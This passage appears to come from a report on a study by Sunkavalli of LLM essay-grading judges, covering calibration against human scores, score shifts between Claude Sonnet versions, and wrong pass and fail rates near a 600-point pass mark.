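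Calibration reduced the bias directly. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on a small set of essays, then subtracted the average difference from the judge's other scores. This lowered the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays and to 160 with 100, so the first 10 essays gave most of the benefit. A single correction can't fix a judge whose strictness depends on the quality of the essay, a pattern Sunkavalli observed on some of the English essay sets.

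The correction also applies to only one version of a judge. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, which a school could mistake for a decline in its students' writing. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

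The effect on students was largest near a pass mark. With the mark set at 600 points, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under one strict judge. Calibrating the judge with 100 essays reduced these wrong failures to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result, because the judge and the human graders disagreed about which essays were better.
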